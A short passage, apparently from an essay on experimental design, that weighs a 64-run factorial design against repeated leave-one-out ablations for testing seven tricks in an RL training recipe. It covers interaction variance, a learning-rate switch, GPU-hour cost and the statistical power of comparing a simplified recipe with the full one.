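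With about 100 runs, the 64-run factorial can measure every pair interaction among seven tricks. Removing every pair three times would take 87 runs and estimate the interactions with more than five times the variance, although it would measure them with the other five tricks on, close to the full recipe. The 64 runs can also include an eighth switch between two learning rates, which shows which tricks depend on the learning rate and so which drops would probably shrink after retuning. At ScaleRL's 16,000 GPU-hours per run, 100 runs would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, so most teams could do this only with smaller models or shorter training.

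The factorial results should suggest a simpler recipe. About ten of the remaining runs can be used to retune it, and the other 26 to compare it with the full recipe, with 13 new seeds for each. If s is 1 point and the two recipes are equally good, this comparison has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of more than 1 point from using the simpler recipe.
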